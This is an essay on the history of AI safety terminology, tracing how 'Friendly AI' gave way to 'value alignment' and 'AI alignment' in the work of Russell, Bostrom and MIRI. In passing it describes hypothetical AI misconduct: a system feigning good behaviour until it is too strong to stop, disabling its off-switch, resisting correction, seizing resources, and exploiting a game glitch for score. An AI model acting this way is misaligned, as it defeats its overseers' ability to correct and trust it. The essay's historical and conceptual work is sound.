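# How "value alignment" and "AI alignment" replaced "Friendly AI", 2014 to 2016

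## What was the problem called before 2014?

AI alignment is now the usual name for the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people intend, or in people's interests, and for the research field working on it. Until 2014, the small group of researchers who worried about machines far more capable than humans mostly spoke of "Friendly AI". By the end of 2016, many of them had switched to "value alignment" and then to "AI alignment".

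Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, coined the older name, "Friendly AI". In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that had been renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by 2014. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and introduced many readers to the subject with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, began writing about "value alignment" late that year.

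They worried about a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Much of the writing of the 2000s treated such a system as an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The agent tries to make that number as high as possible on average. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which a superintelligence whose utility function counts paperclips has reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone who interferes. Asking for only one million paperclips does not help much, because the system can never be quite certain that it counted correctly and so has reason to keep recounting with ever more machinery.

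The worry is decades older than any of its names. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described it in a lecture in December 1959. *Science* printed the text the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener began by arguing that machines can outperform their makers. Programs that learned checkers were already beating their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Machines also work faster than people can follow, so an operator may not know something has gone wrong until it is too late to intervene. One of his examples is a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles. Another is the tale of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that where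 people cannot interfere in time, they need to make certain beforehand that the goal they have given the machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

Russell and Yudkowsky made a similar point half a century later, but Wiener gave the problem no name. The statistician I. J. Good didn't name it either. In 1965 he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

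### Friendly AI

The first lasting name for the problem was "Friendly AI", from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length document that the Singularity Institute issued on 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky (2001) defined it as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions in Artificial Intelligence systems" advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He explained that the term meant "a set of external behaviors that a human would roughly call 'friendly'". Any internal design that reliably produced those behaviours would count, and it did not need to copy the human instinct for friendship.

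The 2001 definition was about behaviour, however achieved, but Yudkowsky expected only one way to achieve it, which was to build an AI whose own goals were benevolent. The definition covered AIs at the planning stage and beyond, including systems that had improved themselves far past human level. He therefore ruled out any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it might work for a while but would "fail utterly in the long term". He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force.

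He left open which behaviours counted as Friendly, writing that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers. His own quick summary included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he warned that it would make sense to other humans and not to a young AI.

The capital F marked a technical term, but readers could easily miss it. In everyday English, a friendly machine is one with a pleasant manner, or perhaps a fondness for people. A system could have both qualities and still do enormous harm, or have neither and be Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense. It is hard to establish how many readers the word misled. The 2001 disclaimer about friendship instincts suggests that Yudkowsky saw the risk of confusion early. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a reader who remembered that the term's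 meaning was some way from the plain one and that this "confused people". The recollection is believable, but it dates from long afterwards.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a more definite goal for Friendly AI. The AI should work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown further together, and should act on those wishes where they agree. In the paper's simplest example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision, but he would ask for box B if he knew the facts. The proposal applies the same reasoning to all of humankind's mistakes, including mistakes about what kind of people they would like to be.

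Coherent extrapolated volition was only part of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky listed three requirements: keeping a goal stable while the AI rewrites itself, choosing something good for it to do, and designing a framework for the goal that does not accidentally wipe out the human species. He called the last the hard part. An AI trained to make humans smile, for instance, might end up with a utility function it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He warned that arguing about the content of Friendliness was easy, fun and distracting, but anyone could join in, and a name that suggested moral character invited people to do so. A reader in 2014 might therefore take "Friendly AI" to mean a standard of behaviour, MIRI's technical research, or a plan to carry out humanity's idealised wishes, and MIRI soon began looking for another term.

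### The other names available by mid-2014

"Machine ethics" was the most academic of the alternatives. It covered the moral conduct of machines of any ability, from care robots to hypothetical superintelligences. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main US learned society for AI, held a symposium on the subject in 2005. Mathematical papers on machine ethics dealt almost entirely with programs that reason by explicit logical rules, rather than programs that learn. The name suited the philosophical question of which moral theory a robot should follow better than it suited the part Yudkowsky considered hard, which is an engineering problem whichever theory is right.

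"AI safety" was broader still and included work that didn't require a superintelligence. A 2002 AAAI symposium titled *Safe Learning Agents* had papers on the stability of learned controllers, on adaptive systems in cars and on what monkeys can teach designers about learning safely. People who worried about superintelligence used the phrase more narrowly. *Superintelligence 21*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science. He said that most thinking about "AI safety" had assumed machines that pursue goals and had focused on how to ensure that people would find those goals agreeable.

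"Value learning" named a method. Instead of writing out a machine's goals by hand, designers would have it learn what to value from evidence. Daniel Dewey, a researcher in the same circle, gave the idea a mathematical form in 2011, and LessWrong's *Value learning*, a reference page on the discussion forum that Yudkowsky started, quotes the central passage. The designers give the agent a pool of possible utility functions, together with a probability for each one that depends on everything the agent has observed so far. To judge a possible course of events h, the agent averages over the pool:

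value of h = sum over all U of P(U | h) × U(h)

Suppose a household robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that its owner wants a tidy desk and a 30 per cent chance that the owner wants the papers left alone. If tidying is worth 1 in the first case and minus 10 in the second, its average value is 0.7 minus 3, or minus 2.3, so the robot leaves the desk alone. Asking the owner first would be better still, because the answer would change the probabilities. In Bostrom's version, too, the agent has a reason to learn more about its own values while it acts on its best guess. But "value learning" was too narrow a name for the whole problem, because it described one way of getting values into a machine and left out every other precaution.

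Bostrom called the whole problem "the control problem". *Superintelligence 13*, another post from the reading group, explains how he arrived at the name. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone delegates a task to a person whose interests may differ, such as an employee. Bostrom saw two such problems in an AI project. The sponsor has to get the developers to do what the sponsor wants, which is a familiar problem, and the developers have to get the AI to do what they want, which is a new one. Testing the AI will not show whether they have succeeded, since a system with bad goals may have reason to behave well until it is too strong to stop.

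Bostrom divided the possible answers into two families. Capability control limits what the AI can do. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists four kinds in its entry on the subject:

- boxing, which confines the system and narrows its channels to the outside world;
- incentive methods, which give it reasons to cooperate;
- stunting, which holds down its intelligence or its information;
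- tripwires, which shut it down at signs of danger.

Motivation selection shapes what the AI tries to do. The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* also lists four kinds. Direct specification means writing the goals or rules out in full. Domesticity means giving the system modest goals of limited scope. Indirect normativity means specifying a procedure for finding the right values instead of the values themselves, as in coherent extrapolated volition. Augmentation means starting from a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human one, and making it more intelligent. John Danaher, a legal philosopher who wrote a series of blog posts on the book that summer, stressed in a post on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that developers have to apply any of these methods before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could have a decisive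 advantage over them.

The control problem and Friendly AI overlap considerably but are not synonyms. Bostrom accepts stunting as a control method, at least as a temporary measure, while Yudkowsky refused in his 2001 text to rely on anything of the kind. The names also suggest different ideas of success, with "control" implying that a dangerous AI is restrained and "Friendly" that a benevolent AI needs no restraint.

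### "Alignment" before 2014

The word "alignment", which displaced all of these terms, had already been used in AI. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter presented *User-Agent Value Alignment* at the 2002 symposium on safe learning agents. They too began from the principal-agent problem, twelve years before Bostrom's book, with the user as principal and the machine as agent. They focused on a complication that employers seldom face, which is that a person and a program perceive the world in different terms. For example, a passenger in an automated car cares about comfort and arriving alive, while the car has readings of speed and distance. Shapiro and Shachter asked what conditions must hold before the passenger can trust the car, and proved that designers can always create them.

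*Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio, 2003) describes the model more fully and credits the proof to Shapiro's 2001 doctoral thesis at Stanford. It distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Structural alignment means that the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that also affect the agent's own reward. A car is structurally misaligned if hard braking makes the passenger ill but has no effect on the car's reward. The remedy is to add a sensor reading that can stand in for the passenger's discomfort. Functional alignment, which is the designers' goal, means that the agent always chooses the action that the user would prefer.

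The step from structure to function is short. Write U for the user's utility, x for the situation as the agent perceives it and a for the agent's action. Under structural alignment, anyone who knows x learns nothing further about U from knowing a. The designers then question the user and set the agent's reward for each x to the utility that the user can expect in that situation:

R(x) = E[U | x]

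The expected reward of an action, the sum over x of P(x | a) × R(x), now equals E[U | a], the user's expected utility from the same action. An agent that maximises its own reward therefore does the best it can for its user. However, the method requires questioning, and Shapiro and Gervasio concede that the number of situations to assess can become very large without good stand-in features.

This is recognisably the later idea, and it even uses the phrase "value alignment", but the setting was much more limited. In a simulation of a three-lane freeway, one car learned to drive while several hundred others followed fixed rules. By changing only the reward, the researchers produced a "safe driver" that kept its distance and a "reckless driver" that sought near misses. Even the reckless driver could not choose to ram the car in front, because the reward only affected its choice among manoeuvres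 the program already allowed. A superintelligence that finds its own means would have no such restriction. The method also doesn't cover cases where users cannot state their utility, or where the agent answers to all of humanity. Few people took up the paper, and a count about two decades later found 18 citations.

Sociologists used the word before AI researchers did. The Language Log post *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* points to "Aligning actions", a 1976 paper in which Randall Stokes and John Hewitt studied the apologies, excuses and disclaimers people use to smooth over awkward moments. They used "alignment" both for the way people fit their conduct to one another and for the fit between someone's conduct and the surrounding culture's expectations. The post's author thinks the second sense is exactly the one now current in AI. The two are similar, but Stokes and Hewitt were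 describing talk that repairs a lapse, usually after it has happened, whereas AI researchers want to build systems that prevent the lapse. The post's author also looked for a reference to the sociologists in Yudkowsky's publications and found none.

Dungeons & Dragons players also knew "alignment" as the term for a character's moral allegiance. A commenter on the same post traces this usage to an earlier wargame, *Chainmail*, where it showed whether a creature would fight for Law or Chaos. Nobody has shown that the AI usage came from these games. Before 2014, people writing about AI also occasionally described a machine's goals as "aligned with human values", but they used the phrase as ordinary English, as one might say a manager's interests are aligned with the shareholders'.

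## Who introduced "value alignment", and what did Russell mean by it?

Stuart Russell's earliest known written use of "value alignment" is in a comment on Edge.org, a website where scientists and other writers debate one another's essays. In November 2014 the site's editor, John Brockman, invited replies of up to 500 words to *The Myth Of AI*, by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier accepted that techniques such as face recognition were useful but thought people had built a kind of religion around them. His examples included translation software, which looks like an independent mind only if people ignore the millions of human translators whose unpaid work it uses every day. He thought Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about machines taking over came from the same mythology.

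Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, disagreed, though he mostly criticized the other respondents. His title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell thought a convincing argument that the chance of an AI disaster was more than infinitesimal was enough to justify concern, and he did not claim that disaster would happen. He thought many of the respondents had answered bad arguments, such as those about machines that spontaneously become conscious and evil, and ignored the better ones.

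Russell's argument starts from AI researchers' goal of building systems that make high-quality decisions. Quality means expected utility, and a human designer supplies the utility function. Russell sees two problems with this. First, humanity's values are hard to specify, so the function may not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". Second, whatever the function is, a sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it do its task.

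He then explained why leaving something out of the function can do so much damage. If a system controls n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a factory controller might divide electric power between the machines and a filter on the waste pipe, with an objective that counts only output. The machines could use any power that goes to the filter, so the best setting for the filter under that objective is zero. The factory then pollutes the river because the objective doesn't include it. A better controller will find that setting where a weak one might not, so greater ability makes the mismatch worse.

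Russell pointed out that mainstream AI research aimed to improve decisions regardless of the utility function. He wanted to change that goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He compared this to containment in nuclear fusion, which fusion scientists treat as part of their job. He added that researchers would also need to solve "the value alignment problem" for fairly unintelligent systems that work among people. He did not define the phrase or present it as new.

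The date of Russell's comment matters to the dispute over who introduced the word. A bibliography entry gives 14 November 2014, but that is the date of Lanier's essay. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), a blog post published on 18 November, mentions Russell only in an undated update, which reports that he "has now added" a reply. The comment therefore probably appeared on or after 18 November, and readers were discussing it online before the end of the month.

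Early readers adopted both the adjective "aligned" and the noun "alignment". On 8 December, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which Russell advised, published a summary titled *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). It repeats "provably aligned with human values" but leaves out "the value alignment problem". A forum user who reposted the whole comment used the phrase as a name, in a title that begins with *Stuart Russell* and includes "AI value alignment problem".

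### Learning what people want

Russell explained further in January 2015, in his answer to Edge's annual question, which that year was about machines that think. He argued that a machine can be better at making decisions without making better decisions. A paperclip maximiser may invent incredible technologies, he wrote, but its decisions are "still just plain dumb". AI researchers had followed economists and statisticians in taking the utility function as given, so they could always blame a bad result on the function rather than the system. Russell thought this a poor excuse, because we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works, and he saw no reason to expect less of a machine.

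Russell's proposed method was inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the reward someone is pursuing by watching what they do. A domestic robot that sees its owner make coffee in the morning learns something about when its owner wants coffee. The robot should learn how to help people get what they value, without coming to want coffee itself.

Russell expected this to be hard. People are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, their values vary by region, and nobody knew how far a more capable machine would magnify a small error in its understanding of those values. But he had several reasons for optimism. Books and films hold a vast record of what people do and what others think of it. Machines can share what they learn. Companies that want to sell household robots and self-driving cars have a commercial reason to solve the problem. He also thought a machine could begin with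 very broad assumptions about what people might want and a strong aversion to risk. It would then consult people at length before doing anything serious, like the household robot that asks before it tidies a desk.

The word "provably" drew objections at once. One online commenter pointed out that human beings do not have values provably aligned with one another's, and that "human being" has no mathematical definition on which to base a proof. Another replied that a machine could still serve some combination of people's values reasonably well, unless those values conflict drastically. Russell seems to have had a more modest kind of proof in mind. In slides on the Future of Life Institute's website, under the heading "Value alignment", Russell mentions theorems on "probably approximately aligned learning". The phrase adapts a standard idea in learning theory, where a proof shows that a learner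 with enough data is very likely to be nearly right. Such a proof would cover the learning procedure but could not show that humanity's values are consistent with one another.

The word "value" also caused confusion, and critics later asked Russell whose values he would put into the machines and what entitled him to choose. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he blames the confusion on the word's two meanings. In ordinary speech, values are what people use to settle moral dilemmas, but Russell meant the sense used in economics and AI, where value is roughly the same as utility and measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". That sense fits the coffee example better than it fits his remark in the January 2015 answer that the work would turn moral philosophy into "a key industry sector", so readers had some reason to think he was talking about morality.

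The vocabulary spread over the following months. In April the standfirst of Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), an interview with Russell, described his aim as keeping intelligent machines "aligned with human values". Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, reported on a public lecture Russell gave in Cambridge and listed "containment and value alignment" among the research problems discussed. If containment was a separate problem, value alignment covered less than Bostrom's control problem, which includes confining the machine as well as shaping its goals. The phrase also appeared in the title of a research project, "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", for which Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, lists a recommended award of $342,727.

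### Value alignment as a game

In June 2016, Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley formally defined value alignment in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They begin with Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine and call the danger he described "this value alignment problem". They then explain why ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not solve it. A robot that copies its owner's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person acts as if no robot were watching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because a learner also needs to know where the spare coffee is and what happens if the pot stays on the heat too long.

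Their solution is a game for two players, a human and a robot. At the start, chance draws θ, which stands for what the human wants. The human sees θ and the robot does not, although both know how likely each possible θ was. At every step both players see the state of the world, s. The human chooses an action a, the robot chooses an action b, and each can see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward:

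r(s, a, b; θ)

The best pair of strategies is the one that makes the expected total as large as possible, with a discount factor γ that can make later rewards count for less:

value = E[sum over t of γ^t × r(s_t, a_t, b_t; θ)]

The human teaches and the robot learns because doing so raises the reward they share, not because the rules require it. The robot's objective is always to maximize the human's reward, while its estimate of θ improves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot has an optimal strategy that depends only on this estimate and the current state.

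One of their examples shows how teaching arises. A human and a robot make office supplies, and θ is the weight the human gives to paperclips, with 1 − θ for staples. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that the human strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. The same trade pays whenever one of each plus the robot's 50 is worth more than 92 of a single kind, which for staples means

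51 > 92 × (1 − θ)

and so θ above 41/92, or about 0.446. Below that, the human does better to make two staples and let the robot make 90 more.

The game is also relevant to the other problem in Russell's 2014 comment, that a capable machine will try to stay in existence. In slides for a 2016 programme at MIRI, Russell noted that a robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its off-switch. A robot that is unsure what the human wants has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the human will use it only if that leads to an outcome the human prefers. Russell thus hoped that value alignment would also make a machine accept correction, without a separate restraint.

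But the definition leaves out much of what makes the problem hard. The single human in the game knows θ exactly, and θ never changes, whereas in January 2015 Russell had described people as inconsistent and weak-willed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups of people with competing aims only as an interesting extension. They concede that their main mathematical result depends on someone programming both players with an agreed strategy, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". They also attribute all misalignment to the machine's lack of knowledge, saying that if designers could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in. This leaves out the possibility that designers could choose the right objective and still fail to give it to the machine reliably.

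The group whose values counted also changed. Russell wrote of "the human race" in 2014, but the 2016 game has only one human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a later paper on how to solve such games, describes value alignment as making robots' objectives match those of "their end-users". It cites the 2016 paper and Bostrom's book for the problem, but not the Edge comment.

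### "Robust and beneficial"

Russell was promoting a different name over the same period. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark. The letter called for research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, according to CSER's notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The total number of signatories later passed 8,000.

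A longer document accompanied the letter, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is its published version. "Beneficial" means good for society, and "robust" means that the benefits are guaranteed. This covers a great deal, including unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and the legal liability of self-driving cars. The computer science has four headings:

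- verification, or proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?");
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted consequences ("Did I build the right system?");
- security, or preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders;
- control, or keeping meaningful human control once the system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

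The part on long-term research uses the same headings, and two of them cover Russell's worries from the Edge comment. The mismatched utility function comes under validity, which Russell and colleagues illustrate with a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps its dirt and cleans it up again. Control covers the machine that resists being switched off.

"Value alignment" does not appear in the document. The closest wording is under long-term validity, where Russell, Dewey and Tegmark warn that "aligning" the values of powerful systems with our own is difficult because nobody may be able to spell out human preferences in full. The quotation marks are theirs, and they cite two MIRI reports. An earlier draft, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), dated 23 January, used the word one more time, in its last sentence,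 where they hoped for AI that is robust and beneficial, "and aligned with human interests". In the published version, they replaced that ending with a protest against people who had called the agenda "anti-AI".

Dewey or Tegmark may have written those passages, and a document meant to win over thousands of researchers needed the broadest possible wording. Still, two months after the Edge comment, Russell put his name to a survey of the whole field that used "aligning" only in quotation marks, for part of one of its four headings. He evidently did not yet think of alignment as the name of the field. MIRI itself used the rival name in 2016 for its Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, where Russell showed his off-switch slides.

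### Who suggested the name?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI has given the most detailed account. As he recalls it, Russell and MIRI both wanted a replacement for "the Friendly AI problem" in 2014, and both disliked Bostrom's "control problem". Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation, before anyone was using the name publicly, and both adopted it. Bensinger wrote this years later, partly after a brief talk with Yudkowsky. Nate Soares, a co-author of MIRI's 2014 research agenda, only skimmed a longer version that Bensinger showed him, but said it did not quite match his own memory. He did not say which part, and his doubt may not concern the conversation, because the longer version also covers later changes in MIRI's goals and its use of "alignment".

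The host of an event where Russell spoke asked him whether he had coined the name, and wrote afterwards that Russell said he had not. The host did not record the exact question or Russell's exact words.

A third account, which omits the conversation, comes from a researcher who writes as davidad. In the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, davidad traces the term to Russell's Edge comment and says that Bensinger picked it up from there and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015.

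According to Bensinger, drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. If the Edge comment appeared on or after 18 November, MIRI had about two days to read it and change its terminology. Even if it appeared on 14 November, the earliest possible date, MIRI had less than a week. That is possible, since MIRI was following the Edge debate closely enough to add a note about Russell's reply, but a private conversation in October or early November fits the dates much better. The drafts are also evidence that MIRI adopted "aligned" before 2015, although Yudkowsky may have changed his own usage later than his colleagues.

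The dates do not establish who used the term first. Before the switch, MIRI's drafts already contained phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", so Russell could have heard the word from MIRI and then suggested it as a name. The best reason to believe Bensinger is that he credits someone outside his own organisation. *AI alignment*, a page on Arbital, the reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about the subject, also credits Russell, but only with the phrase "value alignment problem". Bensinger had consulted Yudkowsky, so this may not be independent support.

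Russell's denial that he invented "value alignment" is compatible with Bensinger's story that he suggested it to MIRI as a name for the field. Shapiro and Shachter had already used the phrase in a title in 2002. It is uncertain whether Russell knew their paper. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* treats it as a plausible source for his 2014 wording, but the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does not cite it, even in its discussion of principals and agents, where it would have been most relevant. The most likely reading of the evidence is that Russell did suggest the term to MIRI, but this depends mostly on one man's memory of a private conversation. An email from the autumn of 2014 might settle the question, but nobody seems to have published one.

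## How did MIRI and Arbital turn "Friendly AI" into "AI alignment"?

MIRI changed its vocabulary in private first. Its drafts had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November 2014, but on 13 December it was still announcing an online forum for problems in "Friendly AI". Ten days later it released a research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), which called its subject "superintelligence alignment". "Friendly AI" appears only in the agenda's references, in the title of a 2011 paper by Yudkowsky.

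*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's 2014 technical research agenda, calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". The file cites reports from 2015, so MIRI edited it slightly after its release, but the definition is original. An EA Forum post from the day of the release, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, reproduces the introduction with the same definition. A reader commented there that MIRI's older terms, such as "friendly" and "unfriendly", had seemed silly and anthropomorphic, and hoped that MIRI would stick to clear, objective language.

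### What the 2014 agenda meant by "aligned"

Soares and Fallenstein organised the agenda around three challenges:

- creating an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given;
- specifying beneficial goals formally;
- making sure that the agent helps its programmers to improve its design, because the first version will inevitably contain mistakes.

The definition of "aligned" combines reliability with beneficial goals but does not mention correction. Under a literal reading, a machine with perfect goals that refused all correction would be aligned. Correction is on the list because nobody should expect to get the goals right on the first attempt.

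Reliability takes up about six pages of the agenda, while correction and value learning get little more than a page each. The reliability section has four topics, none of which is about what humans value:

- Realistic world models. An agent has to reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that had to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers, a trick it could not have found in a simulation without those tracks.
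- Decision theory. To choose well, an agent has to work out what would happen if it did things that it will not in fact do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. An agent that plays against an exact copy of itself and treats the copy's move as fixed will choose betrayal, although the copy is certain to do whatever the agent does.
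- Logical uncertainty. An agent may know exactly how a machine works and still not have had time to calculate what the machine will do. Standard probability theory assumes that it has already done the calculation.
- Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds a smarter successor needs grounds to trust it, but cannot predict everything the successor will do, since otherwise the successor would not be smarter.

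Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that some people thought this sounded more like general AI theory than alignment research. In reply, they cited Claude Shannon's 1950 description of an ideal chess player, which searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can do that, but a programmer who doesn't know the ideal will find it hard to judge whether a shortcut approximates it well. They conceded that their research might help people build intelligent systems of any kind. But they thought others might reach superintelligence with methods that nobody understood, and that nobody would probably be able to align such a system. "Alignment" therefore included the question of whether a machine can be aimed at a goal, whatever the goal is. They called a design that can be aimed in this way "alignable".

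Programmers can fix an ordinary program by shutting it down and editing the code, but a very capable agent may have reasons to prevent this. Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents to be "corrigible", meaning that they reason as if they might be flawed and so accept correction. They treated correction separately from values because they did not think uncertainty about values would be enough. An agent that learns values by observation still has an incentive to protect its method of learning them, even if the method is faulty. Russell's off-switch argument of 2016 was more hopeful about such uncertainty.

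The last topic is value learning. Their example is a superintelligence that sets out to cure cancer by stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnapping test subjects. Understanding what its designers meant would not stop it, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. The designers must also build the machine to care about their intentions, which it has to learn. But it may learn the wrong lesson from examples. A machine trained on pictures of happy and suffering people might conclude that humans value human-shaped objects that look happy, and manufacture animatronic dolls.

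In *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, a March summary for FLI's website, Soares (2015) likewise treats value learning and corrigibility as separate research problems. Both belong to the larger task of building systems "reliably aligned with human interests".

One weakness of the agenda as a source of definitions is that Soares and Fallenstein sometimes used "aligned" more narrowly than they had defined it. They warned, for instance, that a machine with a poor decision theory could behave badly "even if otherwise aligned with human interests". By their own definition, such a machine would not be aligned, because it would not pursue its goals reliably. In that warning, "aligned" can only mean that the machine's goals are good, which is close to what Russell meant by "value alignment".

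They were also vague about whose interests count. The title refers to human interests, but in the section on value learning, the agent learns its operators' preferences. In a footnote, they add that the right group might be all humans or all "sapient creatures". They saw the danger of giving a few operators total control over a superintelligence, but mostly left the moral questions aside.

### Why MIRI dropped "value"

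Bensinger has given two reasons why MIRI preferred "alignment" to "value alignment". MIRI did not want people to mistake the value learning problem for the whole alignment problem. He also finds "value alignment" confusing, because it suggests that humans and machines both have values and that the task is to bring the two sets together. In everyday speech, values belong mostly to people, whereas "goals" and "preferences" are more neutral. Yudkowsky had long used "values" for what humanity truly wants, so a machine's objective was not a value in his sense.

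The 2014 agenda fits the first reason well, since value learning is only one of its six topics. But Bensinger was writing years later, and his account makes the choice sound more settled than it was. MIRI used "aligned" without "value" from the start, but didn't settle on a noun until the summer of 2016.

On 4 May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a second research programme called "value alignment for advanced machine learning systems". The programme's title still began with "Value Alignment" on 15 July, in a note MIRI added to its 2014 release post, *Our new technical research agenda overview*. By 27 July, when MIRI announced the finished agenda in *New paper* (2016), it had dropped "Value" and the title was "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". MIRI gave no reason for the change in the announcement, and Bensinger's explanation does not mention it.

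The longer title fitted the new agenda badly, probably because most of the agenda's eight research problems concern precautions that would be useful even if nobody had managed to teach a machine human values. A chart in the July announcement puts seven of the eight under "error tolerance", the work of limiting the damage when a machine's objective is wrong. One is to design a system that stops when it has achieved its goal reasonably well. Another is to make a classifier err on the safe side, so that a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty assumes the cat is not food.

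### What had changed by July 2016

MIRI started the new programme because its expectations about how advanced AI might arrive had changed. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI made no assumption about whether advanced AI would resemble existing machine learning, in which programs learn from data. By May 2016, MIRI thought recent progress with neural networks justified asking what would happen if similar techniques led to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can reason as broadly as a human. Three researchers, half of the team, were to spend most of their time on this question.

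MIRI also shifted its focus to "task-directed" AI, which does limited jobs on instruction and does not look for the best possible result. For example, a task-directed AI asked to build a house for a homeless family should not tear down the neighbours' houses for materials. An AI that carried out coherent extrapolated volition would instead be what Bostrom calls a "sovereign", an AI that tries to improve the world on a large scale over the long term.

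Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked how designers can make a system's behaviour "aligned with the interests of the operators". The 2014 title had referred to human interests. Taylor and colleagues do not explain the change, but it suits task-directed AI, because the people who set a limited task are the natural judges of whether the machine did what they meant. Elsewhere they wanted systems to follow their operators' intentions "without posing risks to society at large", but the phrase in their central question does not exclude a machine that serves its operators and harms other people.

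Taylor and colleagues quoted Russell's 2014 Edge comment for the two main obstacles to "AI alignment", the difficulty of specifying human values and a capable system's tendency to preserve itself and acquire resources. They called for research on "value specification" to address the first and "error tolerance" to address the second. Russell had not said whether "the value alignment problem" covered both.

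One of Yudkowsky's requirements from *Creating Friendly AI* survived the change of name. Taylor and colleagues considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not discovering some fact or not thinking of some strategy. They illustrated the problem with a program that learns video games by trying to raise its score. A better learner is more likely to find a glitch that gives it a huge score, and may then stop playing the game its programmers care about.

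By August 2016, "AI alignment" was MIRI's usual name for its work. In a strategy update on 5 August, MIRI (2016) described technical progress on AI alignment as its main goal "since 2013". The work may have had that goal since 2013, but at the time MIRI called it Friendly AI research. In the same update, MIRI gave much higher priority to value specification, which it had treated as a low priority in 2015, and to error tolerance, on which it had made less progress than it expected.

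### The renaming of the 2014 agenda

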